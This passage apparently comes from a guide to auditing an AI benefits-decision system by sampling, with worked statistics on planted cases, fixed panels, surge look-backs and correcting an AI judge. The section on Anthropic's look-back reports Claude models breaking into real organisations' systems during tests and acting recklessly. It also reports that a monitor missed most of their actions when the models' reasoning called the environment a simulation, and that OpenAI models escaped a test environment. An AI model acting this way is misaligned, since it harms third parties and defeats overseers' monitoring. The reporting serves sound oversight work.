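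Staff may resent being tested in secret, and hiding the whole programme would probably make that worse. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) announced its programme in a press release, but its analysts did not know which cases were tests. The agency can also announce its programme, publish the overall results and promise not to use them for discipline. It would lose little by making that promise, since it could learn almost nothing about one person from two planted errors a month.

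### Re-running a fixed panel

A fixed panel tests the AI without the caseworkers. The agency keeps, say, 500 past cases with settled answers and runs them through the AI whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or the rules it works from. If a supplier can update the model without notice, the agency should also re-run the panel on a schedule.

Suppose the results before and after an update are:

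| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 450 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 38 |

Accuracy has fallen from 92.0% to 90.4%. If these results came from two separate sets of 500 cases, the fall could easily be due to chance (p-value of about 0.37). But both versions answered the same cases, and only 12 results changed. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only those 12 because the other 488 don't help show which version is better.

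If the update had made the AI neither better nor worse, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 2 or fewer improvements in 12 is

(1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 79/4,096 = 1.9%

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the update has probably made the AI worse. That conclusion calls for some caution if the agency re-runs the panel often, because over 20 harmless updates it could expect up to one result this lopsided by chance.

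The p-value can't fall below the usual 0.05 threshold with fewer than six changes. Five changes for the worse and none for the better give 0.06. Someone should therefore read the changed cases whatever the p-value is. If all ten of the new errors involve joint bank accounts, that pattern is more useful to the agency than the p-value.

How the agency chose the panel also affects the result. Many AI systems can answer the same case differently on different runs. If the panel contains only cases that the old version got right, every change will be for the worse, even if nobody has altered the AI. A random sample of recent cases avoids this and lets the agency apply the result to its full caseload. A net loss of 1.6 points would mean about 160 extra AI errors a month, of which about 32 would go undetected at an 80% catch rate. The 95% interval for the loss is wide, though, from about 0.2 to 3.0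 points.

A fixed panel goes out of date because some of the settled answers become wrong when the savings limit changes, and last year's panel has no examples of this year's documents. Developers who see the panel may also adjust the prompt until it passes, which raises the score more than it improves the AI. The agency can replace a tenth of the cases every quarter and hide some cases from the developers. It can still compare two versions of the AI as long as both answer the same current panel.

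### Watching one office or case type

Public health agencies use the word "sentinel" for selected clinics that report flu-like illness every week. Agencies can use these reports to detect the start of the flu season long before anyone could count all the cases. The reports don't measure how many people in the country have flu, because the agencies did not choose the clinics at random and many sick people never visit a clinic.

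The benefits agency could watch a type of claim in the same way. Suppose 250 claims a month come from self-employed people, whose accounts are the hardest documents for the AI to read, and 4% of the decisions on these claims are normally wrong. The second line reviews 50 of them every month and raises an alarm if it finds six or more defects. At the normal error rate, it would find two on average, and a false alarm would occur about once in 70 months.

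If a fault in the AI raises the defect rate for these claims to 20%, there is a 95% chance of an alarm in the first month. The agency's overall rate would rise only from 2.0% to 2.4%. A random sample of 400 would then contain between nine and ten defects on average instead of eight, a difference nobody would notice. The drawback is that 50 reviews a month go to 2.5% of the caseload, and they will miss a fault that affects only employed claimants. The agency should therefore use sentinel reviews where it expects new faults to appear first, such as the office that gets each new version of the AI before the others.

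### Why sentinels can't give the defect rate

The number of defects depends on three quantities:

defects = AI errors × (1 − catch rate) + wrongful overrides

Planted errors measure only the catch rate. If the AI got worse and made 1,600 errors a month instead of 800, caseworkers might still catch 80% of the planted ones. The sentinel result would not change, while escaped errors doubled from 160 to 320. A fixed panel might show that the AI had got worse, but not what caseworkers do with its answers. A watched case type covers all three quantities, but only for claims of that type.

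Weighting can't fix this, because a planted case was never part of the caseload and stands for nothing but itself.

Even the estimate of 80 to 270 escaped errors relied on a figure that didn't come from the sentinel cases, the 800 AI errors. In practice the agency would have to estimate that figure from its random sample, which would raise the top of the range to about 300. The random sample also gives a direct estimate of escaped errors. If it contains six, the range is about 70 to 320 a month, which is almost as narrow, and the agency doesn't have to assume that planted errors resemble real ones.

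Planting cases is more useful for errors that a random sample rarely contains. If the AI cites a nonexistent document in two claims a month, a 4% sample will include about one of those claims a year. The agency could plant ten such claims next week and find out how many of the errors its caseworkers notice.

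## How should sampling change after an incident?

The agency draws the samples described so far every month, but it draws a surge sample only when something has gone wrong. Suppose three claimants complain in the same week that the agency refused their claims because of savings that belonged to a relative. Reviewers have seen this mistake before, but never three times in a week.

### What should start a surge

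A single defect is enough to trigger a post-incident sample if the harm is serious, such as a wrongful refusal that led to an eviction. A cluster of similar complaints is also a good trigger, though complaints underrepresent overpayments because people who receive too much money rarely complain. The third trigger is a sentinel alarm, like the one described earlier for self-employed claims.

The agency can also use a control chart, which plots the monthly defect rate against a limit, usually three standard errors above the normal rate. For a random sample of 400 claims with a normal rate of 2.0%, the limit is 4.1%, so 17 defects would exceed it. If the true rate stayed at 2.0%, this would happen by chance only about once in 300 months. But if the true rate doubled to 4%, the sample would exceed the limit in only about 43% of months, and the chart would almost never detect a fault in one small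 group of claims.

The agency should write these triggers down before a cluster appears, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to call the cluster bad luck.

### Containment and a hypothesis

The agency first stops the harm, even before anyone knows the cause, by holding back unsent refusals that rest on savings and having caseworkers decide those claims without the AI. It also saves the AI's outputs, prompts and version numbers before the supplier changes anything. An agency that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the EU's AI Act, can't look back further than that.

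The next step is to form a hypothesis about which decisions share the cause, and to write it so that the case system can search for them. Here the second line suspects that the latest version of the AI treats every account on a bank statement as the claimant's own, even when the statement names someone else. That version has been live for three months, and the case system finds 1,200 decisions from that period with another person's name on a statement, or about 400 a month.

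### How many past decisions to review

The look-back starts with a random sample of the 1,200. If D of the N suspect decisions are wrong, the number of reviews that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one is approximately

n = (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

This is the zero-defect formula from earlier, adjusted for a sample that takes in much of the group.

| Wrong decisions among the 1,200 | Share | Reviews needed |
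|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 57 |
| 24 | 2% | 140 |
| 12 | 1% | 264 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 471 |
| 1 | 0.08% | 1,140 |

If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the agency needs 264 reviews, compared with 299 for a very large group. If reviewers catch only 80% of the wrong decisions, it needs about 330 reviews.

A sample with no defects would not prove that every decision was right. After 264 reviews with no defects, the agency could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 12 of the 1,200 decisions were wrong, but up to 11 people might still be waiting for money.

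### When to review every case

Suppose the agency rounds up to 300 reviews and finds 24 defects, or 8%. That implies about 96 wrong decisions in the group, with a range of roughly 70 to 130. A random sample of 300 ordinary decisions would contain about six defects, so a few of the 24 probably have causes other than the incident. Reviewers should therefore record the cause of each defect.

The sample has confirmed the hypothesis and shown the scale of the problem, but reviewing it corrected only 24 decisions. About 72 more people in the other 900 files are owed a correction. To find them, the agency has to review all 900, starting with the claimants who are likely to be in most trouble. At an hour each, that is more than two months of the second line's normal capacity, so the second line will need help.

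The agency should also review every decision when it owes each affected person a remedy, or when missing even one case would be unacceptable. To be 95% confident of finding a single wrong decision among 1,200, it would have to review 1,140, so it may as well review the other 60.

### Anthropic's look-back

A full review covers only the cases the search has found. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, documents a look-back in which the first search missed some cases. It describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. No person was approving the models' actions one by one, as a caseworker would, but the company took much the same steps as an agency would.

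On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own past runs two days later, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents. It was able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

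That search relied on an AI agent, and it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and identified a fourth incident among them. This incident was from January, three months before the earliest one in the first report.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

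Finding all four incidents again is only modest evidence that the search works. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four one time in 16, and the people who designed this search already knew about them. A random sample of the 472 million unflagged transcripts would also be weak evidence. Even if 3,000 sampled transcripts were all clean, that would only put the rate below 0.1%, so there could still be about 470,000 bad transcripts. For events this rare, a better test is to plant varied examples and count how many the search catches.

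Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents after further experiments. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted having relied on what Claude said it believed. One of its monitoring systems had a similar weakness. In the most serious incident, the monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation.

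The benefits agency should therefore use blind re-decision for its look-back. It should also review some claims just outside its definition, such as those where a statement shows only an account number and no name. If the same mistake turns up there, the group of 1,200 is too small.

### Closer review of new decisions

About 20 new suspect claims arrive each working day during the look-back. The second line can check every one before the letter goes out, but it needs a rule for when to start checking fewer.

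In 1943, H. F. Dodge published a rule for when to reduce and increase inspection on production lines. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains, the inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction of them. As soon as a defect turns up, the inspector goes back to checking every unit.

Suppose the agency sets i at 50 and f at one in ten. If p is the defect rate and q is 1 − p, the average number of claims it reviews before easing off is

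(1 − qⁱ) / (p × qⁱ)

At a defect rate of 8%, full review lasts about 800 claims, or two months, so in effect it continues until somebody fixes the fault. At 1%, it lasts about 65 claims, or a little over three days. An adjudicator should confirm each defect before the count restarts, because a 2% false-alarm rate would nearly double the 65 claims.

Over the long run, the share of claims that the second line reviews is

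F = f / (f + (1 − f) × qⁱ)

which is 88% at a defect rate of 8% and 16% at 1%. If reviewers correct every defect they find, the defect rate among the letters that go out is p × (1 − F). With these settings it never exceeds about 2.2%, whatever the value of p.

That ceiling assumes a steady defect rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a different ceiling without this assumption. The worst case would be an AI that got everything right under full review and everything wrong as soon as sampling began. On average, nine wrong letters would go out before a reviewer caught the tenth. Fifty correct letters would follow under full review, and then the cycle would repeat. That makes 9 wrong letters in every 60, or 15%. A faulty update that goes live just after the agency switches to sampling would have a similar effect for a while,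 so any update should send these claims back to full review.

### Switching rules and the exit

Manufacturers that inspect goods in batches often use ISO 2859-1, an international standard that grew out of the US military's MIL-STD-105. Its scope includes records and administrative procedures, according to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999). Inspection starts at a "normal" level and can become "tightened", which means that the batch has to meet a stricter pass mark. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the thresholds:

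| Change | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 out of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive batches pass |
| Tightened to stopping altogether | 5 batches fail while inspection is tightened |

The military version has the same thresholds. Once inspection has stopped, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) allows it to resume only after corrective action, and at the tightened level. A new edition of the ISO standard came out in January 2026, but the main changes listed in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) don't include these thresholds.

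Suppose the agency treats each week's decisions as a batch and reviews a random sample of 100. With monthly batches, returning to normal inspection would take at least five months. A batch passes if its sample contains no more than five defects under normal inspection, or three under tightened inspection. A later section covers how to choose these limits.

At a true defect rate of 2%, the chance of two failures in five weeks is only about 0.2%, so the agency would rarely tighten inspection by mistake. At a defect rate of 5%, the chance is 63%. Returning to normal inspection requires passing five tightened weeks in a row. The chance of that is about 0.1% at a 5% defect rate and only 47% at 2%, so even an operation with an acceptable defect rate may stay under tightened inspection for a while.

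Passing batches is not quite enough for an exit rule, because a fault can go quiet without anyone having fixed it. Under another US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, inspection can return to normal only when five consecutive batches have passed and the cause has been corrected. The benefits agency could adapt this by ending the surge only when:

- the supplier has fixed the fault, and the AI now gets the incident's own cases right;
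- reviewers have checked 299 suspect claims decided since the fix and found no defect with the same cause, which puts the rate of such defects below 1% with 95% confidence;
- everyone affected has had their claim decided again.

The second condition counts only defects with the same cause. If it counted every defect, the surge might never end, because at an ordinary defect rate of 2% the chance of 299 reviews with no defects is about 0.2%. The condition is also much stricter than Dodge's 50 clean claims, which only put the rate below about 6%. Under full review, the agency would reach 299 in three weeks. If it reviewed only one claim in ten after the first 50, it would need about six months.

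The agency has to write down its rule for ending the reviews before the results come in. Suppose it reviews 25 suspect claims a week and stops after the first week without a defect. If the fix has only halved the defect rate, to 4%, the agency still has an 83% chance of stopping within four weeks.

### Keeping surge results out of the trend

The month's figures now look like this:

| Sample | Reviews | Defects | Raw rate |
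|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly random sample | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| Surge | 300 | 24 | 8.0% |
| Both together | 700 | 32 | 4.6% |

The defect rate for the whole caseload is still about 2.0%. Suspect claims make up 4% of the caseload and roughly the same share of the random sample, but pooling the two samples raises them to about 45% of the reviews. The pooled defect rate is therefore 4.6%. A manager who saw 2.0% last month and 4.6% this month would think that quality had fallen sharply, and would then credit the fix with a large recovery when the surge ended.

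The agency could combine the samples correctly by treating the suspect claims as a stratum with a weight of 4%. If seven of the eight defects in the random sample came from other claims, the combined estimate would be about 2.1%. The standard error would fall only from 0.70 to 0.66 percentage points, because the estimate for the other 96% of the caseload would still depend on the same random reviews. Reporting the surge separately is simpler.

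Counts of defects are even more misleading than pooled rates. This month's report would show 32 defects instead of 8, mostly because reviewers looked at more files and looked where they expected trouble. Doubling a purely random sample would also double the count without any change in quality. Reviewers may also become more alert after an incident. If they caught 90% of defects instead of 80%, the measured rate would rise from 1.6% to 1.8%, assuming that adjudicators remove the false alarms.

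### Why the rate may fall anyway

Suppose the agency also starts a surge whenever the monthly random sample contains 12 or more defects. At a steady true rate of 2.0%, chance alone would trigger a surge about one month in nine. The next month's sample would contain eight defects on average, and would have at least an 89% chance of containing fewer than the month that triggered the surge. Whatever the agency did in between would seem to have worked, even if it had no effect. This is regression to the mean, which happens because an unusually bad result is partly bad luck that is unlikely to repeat.

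A fairer comparison leaves out the month that triggered the surge and compares the months before it with the months after. Even this may miss a real improvement. Fixing the misread accounts would prevent about 24 defects a month, which would lower the overall defect rate by 0.24 percentage points, but a comparison of six months before with six months after has a standard error of 0.4 points.

The agency can get a much clearer answer from the suspect claims. The look-back found defects in 8% of them, and that figure isn't subject to regression to the mean, because the agency drew the sample at random after the complaints arrived. If the defect rate among new suspect claims drops to around 2%, the fix has probably worked.

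## How can one review budget cover all four samples?

Planted cases take time to prepare, and a surge takes reviewers away from the monthly samples. The benefits agency therefore has to divide its 400 reviews among the four kinds of sample before it knows what will happen that month.

### The four samples compared

| Sample | Question it answers | How the agency chooses cases | Can it project the result to the caseload? | Typical failure | When to use it |
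|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | How often are decisions wrong, overall and in each group? | At random within each group | Yes, with weights | Too few defects to show a small change | Every month |
| Risk-based | Where are the defects, and what causes them? | At random, with better odds for riskier cases | Yes, if every decision had a known chance above zero | Someone quotes the raw rate as the agency's | Every month, once there is a usable risk score |
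| Sentinel | Do caseworkers catch AI errors, and has the AI changed? | By hand, or made to order | No | Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones | After updates, and for errors too rare to sample |
| Surge | How far has this fault spread? | From decisions that share a suspected cause | Only to the suspect group | The agency defines the group too narrowly | After an incident |

The council of US federal inspectors general (CIGIE, 2021) divides audit sampling into statistical samples and targeted reviews. Stratified and risk-based samples are statistical, and sentinel cases are targeted. A post-incident look-back combines the two, because the agency picks the suspect group by judgement and then samples from it at random.

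### A monthly plan for 400 reviews

In an ordinary month, the agency could give 200 reviews to the stratified sample, 120 to the risk-based sample and 40 to sentinel cases, and reserve 40 for a surge. The stratified sample gets the largest share because it still works when the risk score is wrong.

Suppose a planted case takes about as long to prepare and check as an ordinary review. The 40 sentinel cases could then be 30 AI errors and 10 correct recommendations that look doubtful. If caseworkers catch 24 of the 30 errors, the catch rate is between 61% and 92%, which is too wide a range to act on. Over three months, 72 catches out of 90 would narrow the range to about 70% to 88%.

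The 40 reviews in reserve are enough for a first check of an incident but not for a full look-back. If 8% of the suspect decisions are wrong, as in the earlier example of misread bank accounts, 40 random reviews have a 96% chance of finding at least one defect. The full look-back in that example took 300 reviews. To staff a full look-back, the agency should take reviewers from the risk-based sample first and leave the stratified sample alone, because the stratified sample provides the trend that managers will most want to see that month.

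### Combining the stratified and risk-based draws

The agency can estimate one defect rate from the 320 stratified and risk-based reviews if it draws the two samples independently. That means drawing the risk-based sample from the full list, including decisions already in the stratified sample.

Take a high-risk decision. The stratified sample draws 40 of the 500, so it misses this one 92% of the time. The risk-based sample draws 75, so it misses it 85% of the time. Both miss it with probability 0.92 × 0.85, or 78.2%, which leaves a 21.8% chance that at least one of them picks it. In general, with a and b as the two chances of selection,

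inclusion probability = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

| Stratum | Stratified reviews | Risk-based reviews | Inclusion probability | Weight | Different decisions reviewed | Expected defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 100 | 20 | 1.5% | 66.8 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Medium risk | 60 | 25 | 5.6% | 17.9 | 84 | 3.4 |
| High risk | 40 | 75 | 21.8% | 4.6 | 109 | 13.1 |
| All decisions | 200 | 120 | | | 313 | about 18 |

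These figures apply when the risk-based draw treats all decisions in a stratum alike. If the risk score varies within a stratum, the agency has to apply the formula to each decision separately.

About seven decisions a month are selected in both draws. Reviewers read and count them once, and the agency can use the hours saved for second readings. Adding the two selection chances (8% + 15% = 23%) would count the overlap twice and make the weight for high-risk decisions too small.

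If reviewers find 1, 4 and 12 defects in the three strata, the estimate is 1 × 66.8 + 4 × 17.9 + 12 × 4.6, or about 193 defects, which is 1.9% of decisions. The raw rate would be 5.4% (17/313).

The standard error of the estimated defect rate is about 0.81 percentage points, compared with 0.92 for the 200 stratified reviews alone, and reviewers find about 18 defects instead of 8. A purely random sample of 400 would reduce the standard error to 0.70 points, but reviewers would find only 8 defects. Low-risk decisions still make the estimate unstable, because reviewers will find no low-risk defect in about 30% of months, and each one they do find adds 0.67 points to the estimate.

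Samples can also be combined by removing the first from the list before drawing the second. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI, first audited 200 passages, deliberately favouring those the AI models had flagged. It then removed these from the list and drew 800 of the remaining 26,079 at random within 150 small groups. Each of the original 200 has a weight of one, so it represents only itself. This method works even if someone picked the first set by hand, but those reviews then provide no information about the rest of the list. If the agency treated its 120 risk-based reviews this way, the standard error would be about 0.90 points instead of 0.81.

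A single draw can also mix the two aims. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) proposes a method for checking labels in which a fixed share of the selection probability follows the size of each group, and the rest favours groups where the outcome is more uncertain. The method updates the probabilities after every check, and can do so because it uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often someone looks at the results. The intervals in this benefits example don't have that property, so the agency should fix its probabilities in advance. Two separate draws also give the agency a plain stratified sample that it can report alone if anyone questions the risk score.

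### Why sentinel and surge cases stay out of the estimate

Planted cases were never part of the caseload, and the other sentinels, as explained earlier, don't represent it.

Surge cases are real decisions, but the agency picked them because of a feature it noticed after designing the strata, such as another person's name on a bank statement. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (2026), a paper on auditing document searches, warns that sampling on a new feature within an existing stratum generally introduces selection bias that needs separate treatment. For example, if the 40 surge reviews turned up three defects in low-risk claims and an analyst gave them the ordinary low-risk weight of 66.8, the estimate would rise by about 200 defects, doubling the agency's apparent defect rate.

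If a monthly draw picks a suspect claim, that claim stays in the estimate, because the draw would have picked it with or without the incident.

### How published plans divide their reviews

Utah is testing Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, do a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI passed to a human, and review the whole system once a year. An AI judge also checks every patient interaction.

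This plan has a general sample and a targeted one, but it reserves none of the review budget for planted cases or for a surge. It calls the monthly review "structured" without explaining how the company should choose the cases. If physicians picked the 5–10% themselves, nobody could generalize the result to the other renewals.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has a similar agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The counts are again 250 and 1,000, but Legion's AI also has to agree with physicians over 98% of the time in the first stage and over 99% in the second. The monthly sample that follows is explicitly random, although the office's summary doesn't give its size.

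Sources differ on what Doctronic's 250 refers to. In the agreement, it means 250 patients across the whole system, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post, describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. Counting by group is the better design because common blood-pressure drugs could otherwise use up most of the full-review stage before physicians had seen many requests for rarer medicines.

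Medicare's WISeR model pays companies a share of the savings when they turn down requests for certain treatments, which gives them a reason to refuse too often. Under the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a clinician must review every refusal, and CMS regularly audits the companies' decisions and cuts their pay for inaccuracy. The document gives no sample size or split for those audits.

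The US disability reviews described earlier check human decisions, but the split between their samples is public. Only about 7% of the reviews come from the random sample, and the rest from the risk-based one. In the benefits agency's plan, the stratified sample accounts for 63% of the combined draws. The disability programme reviews so many cases that its random sample is large enough even at 7%. At an agency with 400 reviews a month, the same share would yield only about 28 randomly sampled cases, which is too few.

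### When to change the split

With a new AI, the agency has few past findings to build a risk score from, so it could move all 120 risk-based reviews into the stratified sample for the first few months. With 200 low-risk, 70 medium-risk and 50 high-risk reviews, the standard error would fall to 0.70 points at the invented defect rates, though reviewers would find about 11 defects instead of 18. The agency would also be wise to check the first few hundred decisions before any letters go out, as Utah does. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) wrote that Doctronic must show consistent safety in the first phase before starting the second. About three months into the pilot, it was still in the first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

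Once the system has been stable for a year, the agency could move reviews towards risky cases, but the gain would be modest. Suppose it cuts the stratified sample to 140 (80/36/24) and raises the risk-based one to 180 (20/40/120). Reviewers would find about three more defects a month, and the standard error of the estimated rate would rise from 0.81 to 0.88 points. The agency could reasonably keep the current split and report the rate quarterly, with a standard error of about 0.47 points.

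Splitting a random sample differently won't help much with very rare but grave harms. If the agency can identify the decisions that could cause such harm, it should review all of them. Suppose 30 refusals a month go to people who have told the agency they face eviction. The second line can put these refusals in a separate stratum and check each one before the letter goes out, using 30 of the risk-based reviews. Each refusal then has an inclusion probability of 100% and a weight of one.

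*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a similar design for checking three AI models that sorted administrative texts into research and non-research. The researchers grouped the texts by how the models had voted and gave texts involving larger sums a higher chance of selection. They checked the texts of the 71 largest research grants and commitments in full, but 391 texts without a positive sampling size had no chance of selection. If an agency copied this design and its case system recorded refusals as awards of £0, sampling in proportion to money would never select a refusal.

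A small caseload needs a fixed number of reviews instead of a percentage. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, or about 257 a month, according to state data reported by the broadcaster KUER and cited by Nonalgorithmic. Reviewing 5–10% of them would mean 13 to 26 reviews a month. Even if 26 reviews found no defects, the true defect rate could still be 11%. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the requests itself, and reviewing 5–10% of those would mean at most seven reviews a month.

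An office with 300 decisions a month could put most of its reviews into one random sample, combine several months of results before reporting, and drop the risk-based sample. It should also be wary of planting cases, since 30 planted errors would more than double the 24 or so that its AI makes in a month. Re-running a fixed panel of cases avoids this problem.

### Spending an unused surge reserve

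Reviewers' hours don't carry over, so the agency should release the reserve on a set date, such as the 20th, if no surge has started. The reserve is best used for 40 more random reviews of low-risk decisions, where the estimate is weakest. This third independent draw would raise the inclusion probability for low-risk decisions to 2.0% and lower their weight to about 50. The standard error for the overall rate would fall from 0.81 to 0.72 points, nearly as low as with a purely random sample of 400.

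The agency must not base the release on the month's results so far. If it added reviews only when early results were bad, the extra cases would tend to correct estimates that were too high by chance but not those that were too low, so the average would be too low. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing AI benchmarks, similarly lets auditors adapt their allocation to pilot data but not to the outcomes of the final audit. A small bias in the opposite direction arises if a high defect count in the monthly sample triggers a surge, because the agency then adds reviews only after lower counts. It should mark the surge months in its records.

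### What to write down before the draw

tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post about reviewing AI-written code, warns that "an unstated policy cannot be defended or budgeted". The agency should settle eight things in writing before it draws the sample:

| Item | What the agency records |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | The query that produces the list, the dates it covers and the number of decisions on it |
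| Strata | The rule that puts each decision in exactly one stratum |
| Inclusion probabilities | Each decision's chance of selection in each draw |
| Random seed | The number that starts the computer's random draw |
| Reviewer assignment | How cases reach reviewers, what reviewers can see, and which cases get a second reading |
| Defect standard | The version of the rules that applies, and how to count inconclusive cases |
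| Thresholds | The results that start or end a surge, or that go to senior managers |
| Replacement rules | What to do when a file is missing or a reviewer has a conflict of interest |

An internal auditor who has the list and the seed can repeat the draw and get the same 320 selections. If the seed isn't recorded, a manager could redraw until an easy sample came up. The agency should freeze the list before generating the seed, because anyone who knew the seed first could reorder the list to keep a particular case out.

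Reviewers should not know which sample a case came from, since they may examine a case more closely if it is labelled "high risk". The plan should also list the documents reviewers receive. In Veskoukis and Kalles's audit of AI labels, the reviewer saw only the source text, the variable's name and the relevant legal passages.

Replacing missing files can hide defects. Suppose the agency can't find 5% of its files, and a fifth of those contain defects. The missing files would then hold 100 of the month's 200 defects. A team that replaced each missing file with the next available one would report a defect rate of about 1.1% instead of 2.0%. It is safer to keep a missing file in the sample as an inconclusive case. Replacement is harmless only for cases that should never have been on the list, such as duplicates, and the substitute should be the next randomly drawn case in the same stratum.

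*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) includes a template for a written plan. The template was designed for testing checkpoints that block unsafe AI releases. It requires thresholds recorded in a time-stamped file, two independent reviewers who can't see the checkpoint's decision, a fixed point for analysing the results, and a log of every deviation. Catapang has not yet reported results from using it.

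The benefits agency should copy all of that except the template's rule on agreement, which excludes items from the main analysis if reviewers' kappa for them stays below 0.6 after a calibration discussion. The two competent reviewers in the earlier example had a kappa of 0.35 only because defects were rare. Excluding the cases they disagreed on would remove many of the real defects.

The plan also needs a rule for stopping early. The US Food and Drug Administration lets its inspectors stop before they finish reviewing a sample of records, but its *Sampling Plans* requires them to report how many they reviewed. If the benefits agency runs out of time after 250 of its 320 reviews, it needs to report that number too. Reviewers also need to have worked through the cases in random order, because the 250 would not be a random sample if they had left the thickest files until last.

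## How do sample results calibrate reviewers, AI judges and confidence thresholds?

The benefits agency can use its sample results to calibrate reviewers and confidence scores, and to correct the defect rate that an AI judge reports. Calibrating reviewers means bringing them to a common standard, so that a file gets the same verdict whoever reads it. A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right, so that about 90% of the recommendations scored at 90% are correct.

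### Calibration sessions for reviewers

In a calibration session, several reviewers decide the same files separately and then compare their answers. Under *Consistency of judgments*, guidance from QCAA, the education authority in Queensland, Australia, a facilitator picks samples of student work, and teachers grade them individually, then compare their grades with the one nominated for each sample. *Call Calibration*, archived US government guidance on monitoring phone calls, adds that everyone should use the same scoring form and that the team should set a target for how far apart scores may be, such as five points at first, and tighten it in later sessions.

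The most useful files for the benefits agency's calibration sessions are those that one reviewer flagged and another passed. If six reviewers each review eight files at an hour per file, a session takes 48 hours, or 12% of the month's review time, so the agency may only have time for one a quarter. When a session shows that the standard is unclear, the agency should reword it and record the date, because a new reading of a rule can change the defect rate even if the decisions stay the same.

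Between sessions, reviewers can learn from the adjudicator's rulings on their flags, but those rulings don't cover the defects they missed. With the reviewer error rates assumed earlier, reviewers flag about 14 of the month's 400 files, and the adjudicator rejects about eight of those flags as false alarms. They also pass one or two defective files, which nobody rereads. Reviewers who hear about their false alarms but not their misses may start to flag less. If their sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the confirmed defect rate would fall from 1.6% to 1.4%, which would look like an improvement. The agency should therefore also show reviewers the defects they missed in planted files and second readings.

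Discussion can also lead reviewers to agree on the wrong answer. Suppose the agency's standard says a refusal based on savings is wrong unless the caseworker first asked who owns the account. Half the reviewers know this. At the session, a confident senior reviewer persuades everyone that the question is optional, and agreement rises to 100%. If 40 of the month's 200 defects are refusals of this kind, the reviewers, who together used to catch half of them, will now catch none, and the measured defect rate will fall by 0.2 percentage points.

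Studies of peer review suggest this risk is real. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* summarises earlier work in which two groups of reviewers discussed the same submission separately. Discussion increased agreement within each group, but agreement between the groups did not increase and often fell. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites similar studies of grant panels, where discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. Discussion may work better for benefit claims because, unlike research proposals, they have written rules to check an answer against.

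The agency can run the same test by splitting its reviewers into two groups that discuss the same files separately. If the groups reach different answers, discussion has made reviewers agree without making them accurate. If they reach the same answer, they could still both be wrong, so each session should include some files whose answers come from outside the team, such as appeal rulings. When reviewers dispute what a rule means, the people responsible for the rule should decide instead of the reviewers voting on it.

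### Correcting an AI judge's defect rate

An AI judge could grade all 10,000 decisions every month, but its raw defect rate would be biased by its mistakes. Suppose its verdicts on the invented caseload are:

| | Defect | Correct decision | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Judge passes | 40 | 9,680 | 9,720 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The judge reports a defect rate of 2.8% when the true rate is 2.0%. The agency can correct this with its monthly random sample. Let f be 1 if the judge flags a decision and 0 if it passes it, and let y be the same for the human reviewer's verdict. For every decision, y = f + (y − f), so over the whole caseload

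true defect rate = average of f + average of (y − f)

The agency knows the first average exactly, because the judge has graded every decision. It can estimate the second from the 400 sampled decisions, which have both verdicts:

estimate = judge's rate over all cases + average human-minus-judge difference in the sample

Here the judge wrongly flags 120 decisions and misses 40 defects, so its 2.8% defect rate is 0.8 points too high. The corrected estimate is 2.0%.

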